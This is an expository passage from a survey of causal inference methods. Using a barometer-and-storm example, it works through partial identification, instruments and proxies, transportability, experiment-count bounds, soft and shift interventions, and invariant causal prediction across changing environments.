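By the same reasoning, P(storm | do(needle normal)) lies between 0.087 and 0.427. The effect of the needle is the difference between these two probabilities, and it lies between −0.20 and 0.80. When treatment and outcome each have two values, the interval for the effect always has width 1 and includes zero, so observational data cannot establish even the sign of an effect without further assumptions.

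The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind starting around 1990. They become more useful when combined with assumptions that are too weak to identify the effect but easier to defend than ones that would. If a low needle never prevents a storm, setting it low every day would produce at least as many storms as now, which raises the lower bound to 0.31. If we also assume that days on which the needle falls by itself are at least as prone to storms as other days would be with the needle set low, the upper bound falls to 0.66. The interval now runs from the pressure model's answer to the needle model's.

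### Instruments and proxies

An instrument is a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment and is independent of the hidden confounders. The magnet from the previous section is an instrument because it always holds the needle at low and its presence does not depend on the weather. The storm rate on magnet days, 31%, is therefore exactly P(storm | do(needle low)).

Most instruments are weaker. If the magnet works only half the time, the needle reads low on 67% of magnet days, and on 26.7% of magnet days it reads low and a storm follows. Applying the argument for the bounds to magnet days alone gives an interval from 0.27 to 0.60. Since the effect of setting the needle does not depend on the magnet, this interval holds for all days, and it excludes the needle model's 0.66. Narrowing the interval to a single number requires another assumption, such as that the needle has the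 same effect every day. The effect is then the difference in storm rates between days with and without the magnet, divided by the difference in the share of low readings, which here is 0/0.33, or zero.

Proxies are recorded variables that reflect a hidden confounder. Suppose seabirds stay ashore on 80% of low-pressure days and 20% of other days, and respond to nothing else in the log. A keeper who knows these percentages can calculate the joint frequencies of pressure, needle and storms from those of birds, needle and storms, then adjust for pressure as before. Usually nobody knows the percentages, but a second proxy can substitute for this knowledge.

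Schott (2026), in *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions*, explains the method with a study of influenza vaccination (A) and hospitalisation for respiratory infections (Y). Health awareness, which nobody can measure well, may influence both. The study also records traumatic injuries (W), which vaccination should not affect, and cancer screenings (Z), which should affect neither injuries nor respiratory infections. Health awareness plausibly influences both. Leaving aside age and gender, the analyst looks for a "bridge function" h that satisfies

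P(y | a, z) = Σ_w h(w, a) P(w | a, z) for every z,

and then calculates P(y | do(a)) = Σ_w h(w, a) P(w). The analyst never reconstructs health awareness. The function h translates differences in injury rates into the differences in hospitalisation that accompany them when awareness varies. This only works if the proxies vary enough with the hidden confounder, and the exclusions are easy to violate. A patient who caught influenza in the waiting room before a screening would already be a small counterexample.

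### Transporting an effect to a new environment

The identification results so far concern one environment. Pearl and Bareinboim ask when the result of an experiment in one population also gives the effect in another, where researchers can only observe. They call such an effect transportable. They represent the differences between the populations in a selection diagram, which adds square nodes, S, to the causal graph, with an arrow from S to each variable whose mechanism may differ. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) points out that leaving out a square node is the substantive assumption, because it means that the mechanism is the same in both populations.

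Suppose that a trial finds an outcome probability under treatment of 0.2 in the young and 0.6 in the old. Half of the trial's city is old, so the average is 0.40. In a second city 80% are old, and otherwise nothing relevant differs. The selection diagram has a single square node, pointing at age, and the transport formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

where the star marks the new population and z stands for age. This gives 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52. The formula is valid if treatment does not affect Z and if Z separates the square nodes from the outcome when researchers set the treatment.

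Reweighting by every variable whose frequency differs would be a mistake. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) contrasts populations that differ in age with populations of equal age that differ in how some recorded trait depends on age. For example, the trait could be reading glasses, worn by 80% of the old and 20% of the young in the trial's city. Researchers with no record of age would find an outcome probability of 0.52 among treated people with glasses and 0.28 among those without. Suppose another city has the same age mix, but free glasses have raised the share of wearers from 50% to 90%. Reweighting by glasses would give 0.50, but the correct answer is still 0.40, because glasses do not affect the outcome and the age mix has not changed. If the population had instead become older, as in the second city, reweighting by glasses would give 0.44 when the correct figure is 0.52. Researchers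 need the diagram to choose the right adjustment, because they cannot determine it from the frequencies of glasses and outcomes.

The do-calculus decides such cases in general. The analyst writes the effect in the new population as P(y | do(x), s) and applies the rules until s appears only in terms without a do. Observations of the new population supply the terms containing s, and the original experiment supplies the terms containing a do. According to *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Bareinboim and Pearl found a complete procedure that produces the transport formula whenever one exists. They give a graphical criterion for arbitrary diagrams in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013).

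Sometimes a causal effect can be predicted only by combining data from several sources. In an example from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), the aim is to predict the effect of A on Y in a target environment where nobody can manipulate another variable, C. One source has only observational data, which show how C depends on A and a fourth variable, B. Another has experiments that set A and C and measure how B and Y respond. Multiplying the probabilities from the two sources and summing over B and C gives the effect in the target environment.

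When no formula exists for an effect, it may still be possible to bound it. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls an effect partially transportable if the sources and the diagram confine it to an interval narrower than 0 to 1, and presents an algorithm that returns expressions for the interval's endpoints. For example, if the age mix of the second city is unknown, the outcome probability under treatment must still lie between 0.2 and 0.6. If at least half of the city's people are old, the range narrows to 0.4 to 0.6.

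A square node in a selection diagram means that a mechanism may differ by any amount, so the diagram cannot express that a drug works only slightly differently elsewhere, or differently only in the old. If the drug works differently only in the old, the trial still determines the contribution of the young, so the average in the second city lies between 0.04 and 0.84.

### When the confounder itself shifts

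Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025) combine proxies with transport in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*. They aim to estimate the effect of X on Y in a target environment where they observe only a proxy of the hidden confounder. In the source environments, they have observational data on X, Y and the proxy. In the basic version, the environments differ only in how often the confounder takes each value.

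Suppose the keeper has never recorded pressure and doesn't know how reliable the birds are, but has logs of the needle, the birds and storms from two seasons. Unknown to the keeper, pressure is low on 30% of days in one season and 60% in the other. In a third season, the keeper records only that the birds stay ashore on 50% of days.

| | First season, needle low | Second season, needle low | Third season, all days |
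|---|---|---|---|
| birds ashore | 67.6% | 75.9% | 50% |
| storm | 65.6% | 75.2% | ? |

The keeper finds weights of about 3.15 and −2.15, which sum to 1 and combine the first two bird frequencies into the third. Because birds respond to pressure in the same way in every season, the same weights reproduce the third season's pressure frequencies. Applying them to the storm rates gives 0.45, the correct value of P(storm | do(needle low)) for a season with low pressure on half of the days. However, the large weights amplify errors, so an error of one percentage point in the first storm rate shifts the answer by about three percentage points.

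The method requires that, at each treatment value, the proxy's distribution vary across the source environments in at least as many independent ways as the confounder has values. Otherwise, identifiability is generally lost. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues tested two estimators on 125 simulated datasets of 20,000 observations each. The average absolute errors were 0.040 and 0.058, and they grew as the data came closer to violating the requirement.

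They also estimated how being first in a list of search results affects clicks on a hotel, using price as a proxy for the hotel's unrecorded qualities. Expedia, the travel site that supplied the data, had ranked the hotels at random in some searches, which provided the true effects for comparison. Across 18 hotels, the average error was 0.044, slightly below the 0.051 from pooling the click rates of 25 other hotels. Price came in five bands, so the method can handle a confounder with at most five values, and hotels probably differ in more ways than that.

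### Predicting while a mechanism changes

Selection diagrams also help with ordinary prediction. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) introduced an early example, the surgery estimator, for cases where the developer has no data from the environment where the model will be used. The paper illustrates it with a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which is unrecorded, raises the risk of cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease. Aspirin relieves chest pain. Prescription habits differ between hospitals, so a square node in the diagram points at aspirin.

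A tool that uses the recorded variables in the ordinary way will partly rely on aspirin as a sign of smoking, and this sign changes from hospital to hospital. Leaving out aspirin doesn't help, because chest pain also depends on it. The only stable option among ordinary conditional predictions is to ignore both and report the base rate of cancer. The surgery estimator instead predicts as if somebody had set each patient's aspirin use to the value on record:

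P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

The prescription mechanism no longer appears in the formula, but the tool can still account for aspirin masking pain. In general, the procedure uses the ID algorithm to find all identifiable predictions of this form and selects the one with the lowest error on held-out training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that it finds a stable prediction of this kind whenever one exists, and that it succeeds in strictly more cases than selecting a stable set of predictors does.

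In their simulations, ordinary regression was more accurate near the training environments, but its error grew quickly as the prescription mechanism moved away from them, while the surgery estimator's did not. The evidence from real data is weaker. They predicted hourly bicycle rentals in one season from the other three, using a causal graph they had drawn themselves. The surgery estimator had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests and beat ordinary regression in four. In the third season of the second year, its squared error was 54.8, compared with 47.7 for regression. This stability protects against large changes in the mechanisms the developer has marked, but it can reduce accuracy if the changes are small and offers no guarantee if the graph is wrong.

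### Identifiability as a computer search

Complete algorithms assume unlimited data and a precise graph. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, propose a looser notion of identifiability for cases where these assumptions fail. The analyst chooses a prior distribution over causal models, a class of estimators, an error tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. A causal quantity counts as identifiable if some estimator in the class comes within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. To search for such an estimator, they draw many models from the prior, simulate a dataset from each, and train a neural network to predict the quantity from the data.

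In one test, a network estimated the effect of raising a treatment by one unit from its natural level, with a hidden confounder affecting both treatment and outcome. The available experiments instead set the treatment at random between −1 and 1. Adding experimental data to observational data improved the estimates, especially when confounding was strong. But the network did worse with experimental data alone than with observational data alone, because the experimental data contained no information about which treatment levels occur naturally.

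A failed search does not show that the quantity is unidentifiable. In another experiment, on effects in individuals, one type of network explained 89% of the variation in the true effects and another only 47%, given the same kind of data. Bynum and colleagues also found that larger datasets could make the estimates worse, whereas identifiability in the usual sense cannot get worse with more data. Success depends just as much on the prior. Someone who gives the pressure model a 99% prior probability can answer 0.31 without looking at the log and be right 99% of the time.

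### If the graph is uncertain

Many of these methods need only part of the causal graph, which partly answers the common objection to all of them that analysts rarely know the graph. To use the back-door formula, the keeper has to know what confounds the needle and the storm, but not how the rest of the weather works. Pearl and Bareinboim add that researchers tend to keep their assumptions private because explicit assumptions attract more criticism than vague warnings about what might go wrong. An analyst who applies a trial's result in another city without drawing a diagram still assumes that the relevant mechanisms are the same there.

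This does not make a doubtful graph more reliable, but the analyst can report how the answer depends on the graph. If the data have narrowed the graph to a Markov equivalence class, the analyst can calculate the effect under each graph in the class. For needle, pressure and storm, the fork and the chain from storm to needle both give 0.31, and the chain from needle to storm gives 0.66. The bounds above do not require a graph.

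Sensitivity analysis lies between assuming a single graph and computing bounds that assume nothing. The analyst starts from the answer that would be correct without hidden confounding and calculates how strong a confounder would have to be to change it. Without confounding, the needle's effect would be 0.66 − 0.13, or about 0.52. Suppose that, even with the needle set to the same position on all days, the probability of a storm is higher by d on days when the needle is naturally low than on other days. The effect is then 0.52 − d. If d is at most 0.1 in either direction, the effect lies between 0.42 and 0.62. Confounding would explain the entire association only if d were 0.52.

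In many fields a hidden difference of that size would be implausible, and an analyst could reasonably conclude that the treatment has some effect. That conclusion would be wrong for the barometer, because air pressure creates a difference of exactly 0.52. The calculation shows how much confounding would overturn a result, but not whether that much exists.

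## What interventions reveal and how many are needed

The keeper can find out whether confounding explains the link between needle and storms by randomising the needle. Each morning the keeper tosses a coin, then fixes the needle at low for heads and at normal for tails. The coin replaces the needle's usual mechanism, so neither pressure nor any other cause of storms, recorded or not, can influence the needle. Pressure is low on 30% of days in both groups, and any difference in storms between them has to come from the needle. Storms follow on 31% of days in both groups, so there is no difference.

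Eberhardt and Scheines point out in *Interventions and Causal Inference* that this balance holds for the population's probabilities. In a sample of 100 days, the shares of low-pressure days in the two groups will typically differ by about nine percentage points by chance. With 10,000 days, the typical difference is about one point.

A needle that jams on some days would work as well as the coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process, which here means that the cause of the jamming is unrelated to the weather.

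Randomising a variable also hides its normal causes. In the coin-toss data, needle and pressure are independent, just as they would be if pressure never moved the needle. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) therefore requires that each variable be left unmanipulated in at least one dataset. An observational dataset meets this requirement for all variables.

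### Which graphs an experiment can separate

Hauser and Bühlmann define equivalence relative to a list of experiments, each specified by the variables it sets. Two graphs belong to the same interventional equivalence class if they can produce the same collection of distributions across the list. This holds exactly when the graphs are in the same Markov equivalence class and, for each experiment, deleting the arrows into the variables it sets leaves both graphs connecting the same pairs of variables.

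Observational data alone cannot distinguish the chain X → Y → Z from its reverse, X ← Y ← Z, or from the fork X ← Y → Z. The table lists the connections that remain in each graph after an experiment.

| True graph | Connections left after setting Y | Connections left after setting X |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Y–Z | X–Y and Y–Z |
| X ← Y ← Z | X–Y | Y–Z |
| X ← Y → Z | X–Y and Y–Z | Y–Z |

One experiment on Y distinguishes all three graphs. An experiment on X identifies the first chain if it is the true graph, but otherwise leaves two candidates.

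In the barometer example, pressure is the middle variable, but the keeper can only set the needle. Setting the needle rules out the chain from needle to pressure to storm but leaves open whether pressure causes storms or storms cause pressure. To settle that, someone would have to change the air pressure over the harbour or start a storm.

### Worst-case counts

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) addresses how many experiments it takes to learn a whole graph over N variables. The result rests on strong assumptions. It requires faithfulness and rules out hidden confounders, selection bias and feedback. It also assumes that the experimenter has no prior knowledge of the graph and that each experiment reveals every independence without sampling error.

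Their argument is about pairs of variables. If an experiment randomises one member of a pair but not the other, it tests for an arrow from the first to the second. If it randomises neither, it shows whether any arrow connects them. If it randomises both, it gives no information about the pair. In the worst case, determining a pair's relation requires either a test in each direction, or a test in one direction and an experiment that randomises neither.

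If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to identify the causal graph of N variables, and in the worst case all of them are necessary. Eight variables can therefore require seven experiments. After only six, two variables would never have been randomised, and if the graph connects every pair of variables, there might be no collider to reveal the direction of the arrow between those two.

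When an experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough (rounded down if N is not a power of two). For eight variables this gives four:

| Experiment | Variables to randomise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 4 | none |

For any pair, at least one of the first three experiments randomises one variable and not the other. The passive run is necessary because all three randomise variable 8. Only the third experiment randomises 8 but not 7. If 7 doesn't respond to 8 there, either 7 affects 8 or the two are unconnected, and only the passive data can distinguish these cases. With seven variables, three experiments are enough because no variable has to be randomised in all of them.

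If each experiment can randomise at most two of the eight variables, five experiments are needed in the worst case. The saving from randomising several variables at once grows with the size of the system. For 1,000 variables, the worst case is 999 experiments if each randomises one variable, and ten if each can randomise any number. Eberhardt and colleagues stress that these bounds are combinatorial, not statistical, so an experiment counts as one whether it takes a hundred observations or a million. They also leave open whether a few complicated experiments cost less than many simple ones.

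One conjecture was that, with hidden confounders, N single-variable experiments, or 2log₂(N) joint ones, would always be enough to identify the causal relations among the N recorded variables. However, *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* constructs models that give the same results in every possible experiment on three recorded variables, x, y and z. An experiment that also set two other variables, u and v, would show that x is a direct cause of z.

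### Choosing each experiment after seeing the last

In the worst case, every pair of variables is connected, and an experimenter may need N − 1 experiments even when choosing each one based on earlier results. Sparse graphs are much easier. Suppose passive data show that 1,000 variables form a line, each connected only to its neighbours, with no colliders. All arrows must then point away from a single source, which could be any of the variables, so there are 1,000 candidate graphs.

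If the experimenter randomises the middle variable, its neighbours' responses show whether it is the source and, if not, on which side the source lies. The experimenter then randomises the middle variable on that side, and continues in this way until the source is found. Nine experiments are always enough. An experimenter who must choose every experiment in advance needs 500, because if neither of two neighbours is randomised, the experiments can't show which of them is the source.

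Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, study the intermediate case, in which a laboratory runs experiments in a limited number of batches. For the line of 1,000 variables, using two batches reduces the number of variables randomised from 500 to 43. The first batch randomises 22 evenly spaced variables, which confines the source to a stretch of at most 43 variables, and the second randomises every other variable in that stretch.

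For general graphs, the benchmark is the minimum number of experiments needed to confirm a correct guess of the true graph. For variables arranged in a line, that minimum is one experiment on the source. With n variables and r batches of experiments, where r is below log n, the proposed algorithm needs at most on the order of r·n^(1/r) times the minimum, and no algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee. When each experiment can depend on all earlier results, the factor is of order log n, as *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (2022) had already established. These results assume no hidden confounders and unlimited data. With a small sample, an early mistake could send the search to the wrong half of the line.

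### Soft and shift interventions

Many real interventions don't cut a variable off from its causes. Eberhardt and Scheines give the example of income. Assigning incomes at random would be extremely expensive, and it would be unethical to assign anyone too little to live on. Researchers could instead give randomly chosen people an extra $10,000 a year. This is a soft intervention because income still depends on education and family background.

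Soft interventions can still reveal the direction of an arrow. The coin that decides who gets the money is independent of education, which affects income, but is associated with anything that income affects. With one soft intervention per experiment, the worst case is still N − 1 experiments. But if each of N − 1 variables has its own coin, one experiment is enough, because soft interventions leave every arrow in place and so don't hide one another's results. For eight variables this means one experiment instead of four, although the seven coins create 128 combinations of conditions. Eberhardt and Scheines warn that the analysis needs more independence tests, with larger conditioning sets, and therefore more data.

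Hidden confounders are a bigger problem, because people with higher incomes will still differ in background after the payments, so comparing health across incomes remains misleading. The researchers can instead compare people grouped by the result of their coin toss, which makes the coin an instrument in the sense of the previous section. This doesn't always work for direct effects. If A affects C, C affects B, and hidden confounders link every pair, soft interventions on all three variables cannot show whether A also affects B directly. Randomising C would settle the question, because A could no longer affect B through C.

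If there are no hidden confounders and observational data are available, soft and hard interventions on the same known targets narrow the graph to the same equivalence class. Yang, Katcoff and Uhler (2018) proved this in *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions*. The result matters for genetics because techniques that suppress a gene often have only modest effects, and even attempts to delete one may fail in some cells.

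A shift intervention is a soft intervention that adds a known amount to a variable, whatever the values of its causes. Knowing the amount can reveal more than an ordinary intervention on the same variables. Take the linear pair B = 2A + N from the discussion of passive data, and add 1 to both variables. The mean of A rises by 1 and the mean of B by 3, because B also receives twice the increase in A. In the reverse model, A = 0.4B + N′, the mean of B would rise by 1 and that of A by 1.4. Randomising both variables at once would reveal nothing about the arrow between them. More generally, Zhang, Squires and Uhler (2021) prove in *Matching a Desired Causal State via Shift Interventions* that shifts also identify which of the shifted variables have no other shifted variable upstream.

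Shifts are mainly of interest for reaching a target, such as turning one type of cell into another by changing the activity of its genes. Exactly one combination of shifts produces any desired set of means. In the example, shifting A by 1 is enough to raise A by 1 and B by 2. When the graph is unknown, the experimenter finds the variables furthest upstream that are off target, corrects them, and checks which others are still off. This can take far fewer experiments than learning the graph. In one family of graphs, made of r joined groups of four variables, finding the right shift takes on the order of log r single-variable experiments, while learning every arrow takes on the order of r.

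### Dividing a sample between watching and acting

Observations from experiments usually cost more than passive ones, so researchers also need to decide how many of each to collect. Lungu and colleagues analyse this for two variables in a linear Gaussian model without hidden confounders. Passive data alone never settle the direction of the arrow. Once a fixed share of the observations comes from an experiment, the posterior probability of the wrong graphs falls roughly as

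e^(−D·N)

where N is now the total number of observations and D depends on the model, the experiment and the share of passive data.

Suppose B = 2A + N, where A and the noise N each have variance 1. If the experimenter sets the cause, A, to 2, well outside its usual range, experimental observations are more useful than passive ones. Their formula gives D ≈ 1.4 if nearly all observations are experimental and 0.8 if only half are. But if the experimenter can only set A to 0.2, the best mix contains about 32% passive data, which raises D from 0.07 to 0.18. Setting A to 0.2 hardly changes the mean of B. Fixing A also reduces the variance of B from 5 to 1, but the analyst needs passive data for comparison to detect this.

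An experimenter who sets the effect, B, needs both passive and interventional data. Setting B does not change A, which rules out an arrow from B to A, but the same would happen if the two were unconnected. Only passive data show that they are connected. With B set to 2, the best mix is about 65% passive and gives D ≈ 0.3, so the evidence accumulates much more slowly than when the experimenter happens to set the cause.

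If the variables are unconnected, the probability of the wrong graphs falls only as 1/√N, even with experimental data, so halving it takes about four times as many observations. All these rates apply to large samples and rely on the model's assumption that both variables have a known mean of zero. Without that assumption, an experiment that sets A to a single value would need something to compare it with.

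### What experiments leave open

Randomisation ensures that nothing else influenced who received a treatment, but the treatment may still change more than one thing. If patients on a new drug also get more visits from nurses, a trial measures the combined effect of the drug and the visits. Eberhardt and Scheines mention such "fat-hand" interventions, which act on two variables together, and note that their counts of the experiments needed do not apply to these interventions. Giving the control group the same number of visits would isolate the drug's effect, but a larger trial would not.

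Some systems limit which interventions are possible. The philosopher John Campbell argues that nobody can perform a hard intervention on a mental state, because a belief induced in a person still depends on that person's earlier beliefs and experiences. In cell biology, the limit may be on how many variables one can set together, since knocking out too many genes at once often kills the cell.

An experiment also measures an effect under its own conditions, so applying the result elsewhere requires the transport assumptions described earlier.

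Finally, experiments compare groups, but some questions are about individuals. In the drug example of Bareinboim and colleagues, 25% of patients would survive if everybody took the drug and 40% if nobody did. No trial can directly show how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug, because nobody can go back and treat them.

In the full model, the drug always saves patients with natural resistance and always kills the others, so the share of the untreated dead whom the drug would have saved is the share who were resistant. That share is 0.0105/0.483 = 0.0217, or about 2%. Among untreated survivors, the resistant share is 0.1079, so about 89% of them would have died if they had taken the drug.

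If 25% of patients in a trial survive with a drug and 40% survive without it, the drug could kill 15% of patients and save none, or kill 40% and save 25%. Combining the trial with the hospital's observational records narrows this range considerably. The records show that 21.5% of all patients took the drug and survived. Since 25% would survive if everybody took it, the remaining 3.5% of patients who would survive on the drug must be among the untreated. Untreated patients who died make up 48.3% of all patients, so the drug would have saved at most 3.5/48.3, or about 7%, of them. By the same reasoning, at least 85% of the untreated survivors would have died on the drug.

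The same combination of data shows how well the physicians chose whom to treat. Untreated survivors make up 22.7% of all patients, and 40% of all patients would survive if nobody took the drug, so the remaining 17.3% must be treated patients who would have survived without it. This means 60% of the treated group would have survived without the drug, while 74% survived with it. The drug therefore raised survival among the patients who received it, even though it would lower survival if everybody took it.

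## Distribution shifts as causal evidence

The keeper cannot change the air pressure over the harbour, but it changes with the seasons. In one season, low pressure is twice as common. If pressure causes storms, only the mechanism that sets how often low pressure occurs has changed. If storms cause low pressure, two mechanisms must have changed together, the storm rate and the chance of low pressure given a storm, which rises from 0.77 to 0.92. The keeper therefore has some evidence about the causal direction without running an experiment.

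Methods that learn from such changes assume that mechanisms stay the same across contexts, except where an intervention acts on them directly (*Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, 2023).

### When a shift counts as an intervention

A change in a conditional probability does not always show which mechanism changed. When the barometer's needle wears out, the probability of low pressure given a low reading falls from 0.79 to 0.39, although the distribution of air pressure is unchanged.

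Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, give a condition under which the causal reading is correct. Suppose there are no hidden confounders, and let Z be the variables that W does not affect. A change in P(W | Z) is then equivalent to an intervention on W's mechanism, because W depends on Z only through its direct causes, so P(W | Z) is the same as W's factor in the causal factorisation. Z can be smaller, as long as it contains all of W's direct causes and nothing that W affects. The condition fails in the worn needle example because the needle is an effect of pressure. It can hold in a hospital where doctors order a blood test based on age and medical history. If the data include everything the doctors consider, a change in P(test | age, history) is a change in how they order tests.

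This reading fails when there are hidden confounders. In the barometer example, an analyst with no record of pressure would mistake the change of season for a change in how storms arise. Subbaswamy and colleagues extend their result to such cases by adding to Z the variables that hidden confounders link to W, directly or in a chain, and the direct causes of those variables. The analyst can then express the shift as an intervention on W, but this does not show that W's mechanism changed. With the barometer, Z would contain only the needle, and the analyst would still make the same mistake.

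Even when the analyst has found the mechanism that changed, the data may not determine how it changed. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, prove that a soft intervention that randomly reassigns a variable's values can turn any conditional distribution into any other. Several such interventions may fit the same data. If a fair coin starts landing heads 75% of the time, the intervention might turn half of all tails into heads, or all tails into heads and half of all heads into tails. Applied to a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the first intervention would give 95% heads and the second 55%.

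Ceriscioli and Mohan assign a probability to each possible shift and update it with every observation. For example, a day with low pressure, a low needle and a storm has probability 0.43 in the new season and 0.14 in the old season with a worn needle, so observing one roughly triples the odds that the season changed rather than that the needle wore out. They prove that planning with these probabilities keeps the mathematical structure that standard algorithms rely on. The proof assumes that the planner already knows the causal graph.

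### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses shifts to find the direct causes of one target variable. The analyst does not need to know which mechanisms changed, provided that the target's own mechanism stayed the same.

1. For every set of candidate predictors, including the empty set, test whether the distribution of the target given that set is the same in all environments.
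2. Keep each set that passes, meaning that the test does not reject it at significance level α.
3. Report the variables that belong to every set kept.

If no environment changes the target's mechanism and there are no hidden confounders, the true set of direct causes, S*, is invariant. It therefore passes with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it passes, the intersection cannot contain anything outside it. Hence the reported set Ŝ satisfies

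P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds without correcting for the number of sets tested, because the method can report a false cause only if the test rejects S* itself. It also does not require faithfulness. However, the method can still miss some causes or report none.

The barometer example shows both outcomes. The target is the storm, the candidates are pressure and the needle, and the keeper compares the original log with one other environment.

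| Probability of a storm | Original log | Low pressure more common | Worn needle |
|---|---|---|---|
| on all days | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| needle low | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| needle normal | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| pressure low | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pressure normal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When low pressure becomes more common, the empty set fails because the overall storm rate changes. The needle alone also fails, but pressure passes with or without the needle. Pressure is the only variable in both sets that pass, so the method reports it as a direct cause of storms.

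When only the needle wears out, the overall storm rate stays at 0.31, so the empty set passes and the intersection of all passing sets is empty. The same happens with any other change confined to the needle, such as a jam.

The method always returns an empty set when given a single environment. With unlimited data, more environments can add causes to the result but never remove them. For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that the method finds all direct causes if, for each variable other than the target, some environment sets that variable alone to a value different from its usual mean. One additional environment can be enough if it disturbs all the predictors at once, or if it changes a direct cause that all the other direct causes affect.

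The method can fail without the condition about the mean. Suppose Y = X₂ + X₃ + noise and X₃ = −X₂ + noise, where all noise terms have the same distribution with mean zero. One environment holds X₂ at 0 and another holds X₃ at 0. Y has the same distribution in both environments and in the observational data, so the empty set passes and the method finds neither cause.

In 100 simulated settings, the invariant prediction method of Peters and colleagues kept the rate of false reports at or below the intended 5%, while every competing method exceeded 40% in some settings. However, invariant prediction had lower power, recovering the exact set of causes most often in 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM.

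They also applied the method to yeast, using data on the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and pooled many deletion strains into another, without telling the method which gene each strain lacked. They checked each predicted cause against the strain lacking that gene, which they had kept out of the analysis. Six of the eight predictions they could check were correct, against about 9% for random guessing. The best competing methods got two of eight. With a looser requirement for how well the model had to fit, nine of 21 were correct. This is decent evidence that the method finds real effects, though it rests on very few predictions. The check also counts indirect effects as correct, so it does not show that the causes were direct.

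### Treating the environment as a variable

Invariant causal prediction ignores some of the information in a shift. The worn needle changed and the storm rate did not, which suggests that the needle does not cause storms, yet the method returns nothing. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) presents a framework that can use this information. Joint causal inference pools the data from all environments, adds one or more context variables that record each observation's environment, and runs an ordinary causal discovery algorithm on the result. The analyst can also supply background knowledge, usually that nothing in the system affects the context and sometimes that no hidden confounder affects both.

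In the barometer example, the keeper combines the logs from two seasons and adds a column for the season. Season and storms are associated but independent given pressure, so pressure is not a collider between them. Nothing in the log can affect the season, so the arrow between season and pressure points to pressure. Since pressure is not a collider, the arrow between pressure and storm must point to the storm. The PC algorithm left this line undirected in the passive data. Running PC on each season separately and comparing the graphs would not help, because both runs would leave the same line undirected.

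In the worn-needle example, the context variable serves the same purpose as the magnet did earlier. It lets us rule out an effect of the needle on storms even if nobody records pressure. Unlike invariant prediction, this argument assumes faithfulness.

Mooij and colleagues use the example of violent computer games and aggression at school. In data from a single context, a causal effect and a shared genetic predisposition can produce the same association. Comparing countries that ban the most violent games with countries that don't can help distinguish the two explanations. If playing causes aggression and nothing confounds the two, pupils who play for the same number of hours should be equally aggressive with and without the ban. If predisposition affects both, pupils who play a lot despite a ban will tend to be more predisposed than those who play as much without one, so their aggression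 will differ. The comparison fails if the ban affects aggression in some other way, for instance because it came with a campaign against bullying.

CD-NOD, a method from Huang, Zhang and colleagues, also adds the time or the environment as a variable. When several mechanisms change, it can extract further information about causal direction. If the mechanisms change independently, the distribution of a cause and the distribution of its effect given the cause should vary independently across environments. In the wrong causal direction, the corresponding distributions tend to vary together, as the storm rate and the chance of low pressure given a storm did above. CD-NOD allows hidden confounders only if they are functions of the time or the environment. This includes an unrecorded difference between seasons but excludes unrecorded air pressure, which varies from day to day.

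### Shifts with unknown targets

In a pooled analysis, the analyst does not need to know what a change acted on, because the arrows from the context variable to the system show which mechanisms the change altered. For the change of season, the only such arrow points to pressure. Pooling is therefore useful for gene deletions, which can affect genes other than the intended one.

With unlimited data, an analyst who doesn't know the intervention targets can learn as much about the causal graph as one who does, provided there are no hidden confounders, faithfulness holds, and an observational dataset is available for comparison. The analyst learns the targets along with the graph. Squires, Wang and Uhler published an algorithm for this case in 2020.

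Also in 2020, Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues studied soft interventions with unknown targets in systems that may have hidden confounders. In such systems, graphs with different intervention targets can fit the data equally well. Suppose the needle did affect storms and nobody recorded pressure. Wear would then change both the storm rate and the chance of a storm given the reading. The keeper could not tell from independences alone whether the wear had acted only on the needle or something had also changed how storms arise.

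### How the inference goes wrong

If the target's own mechanism changes, even the true set of causes fails the invariance test. Suppose storms follow low pressure with probability 0.9 in the new season instead of 0.8. With enough data, no set passes, and the keeper learns only that an assumption is false. Peters and colleagues suggest a remedy for cases where such changes are rare. If the target's mechanism changed in at most two of ten environments, the analyst can keep every set that is invariant across at least eight of them. Wrong sets also pass more easily under this rule, so the method will tend to find fewer causes.

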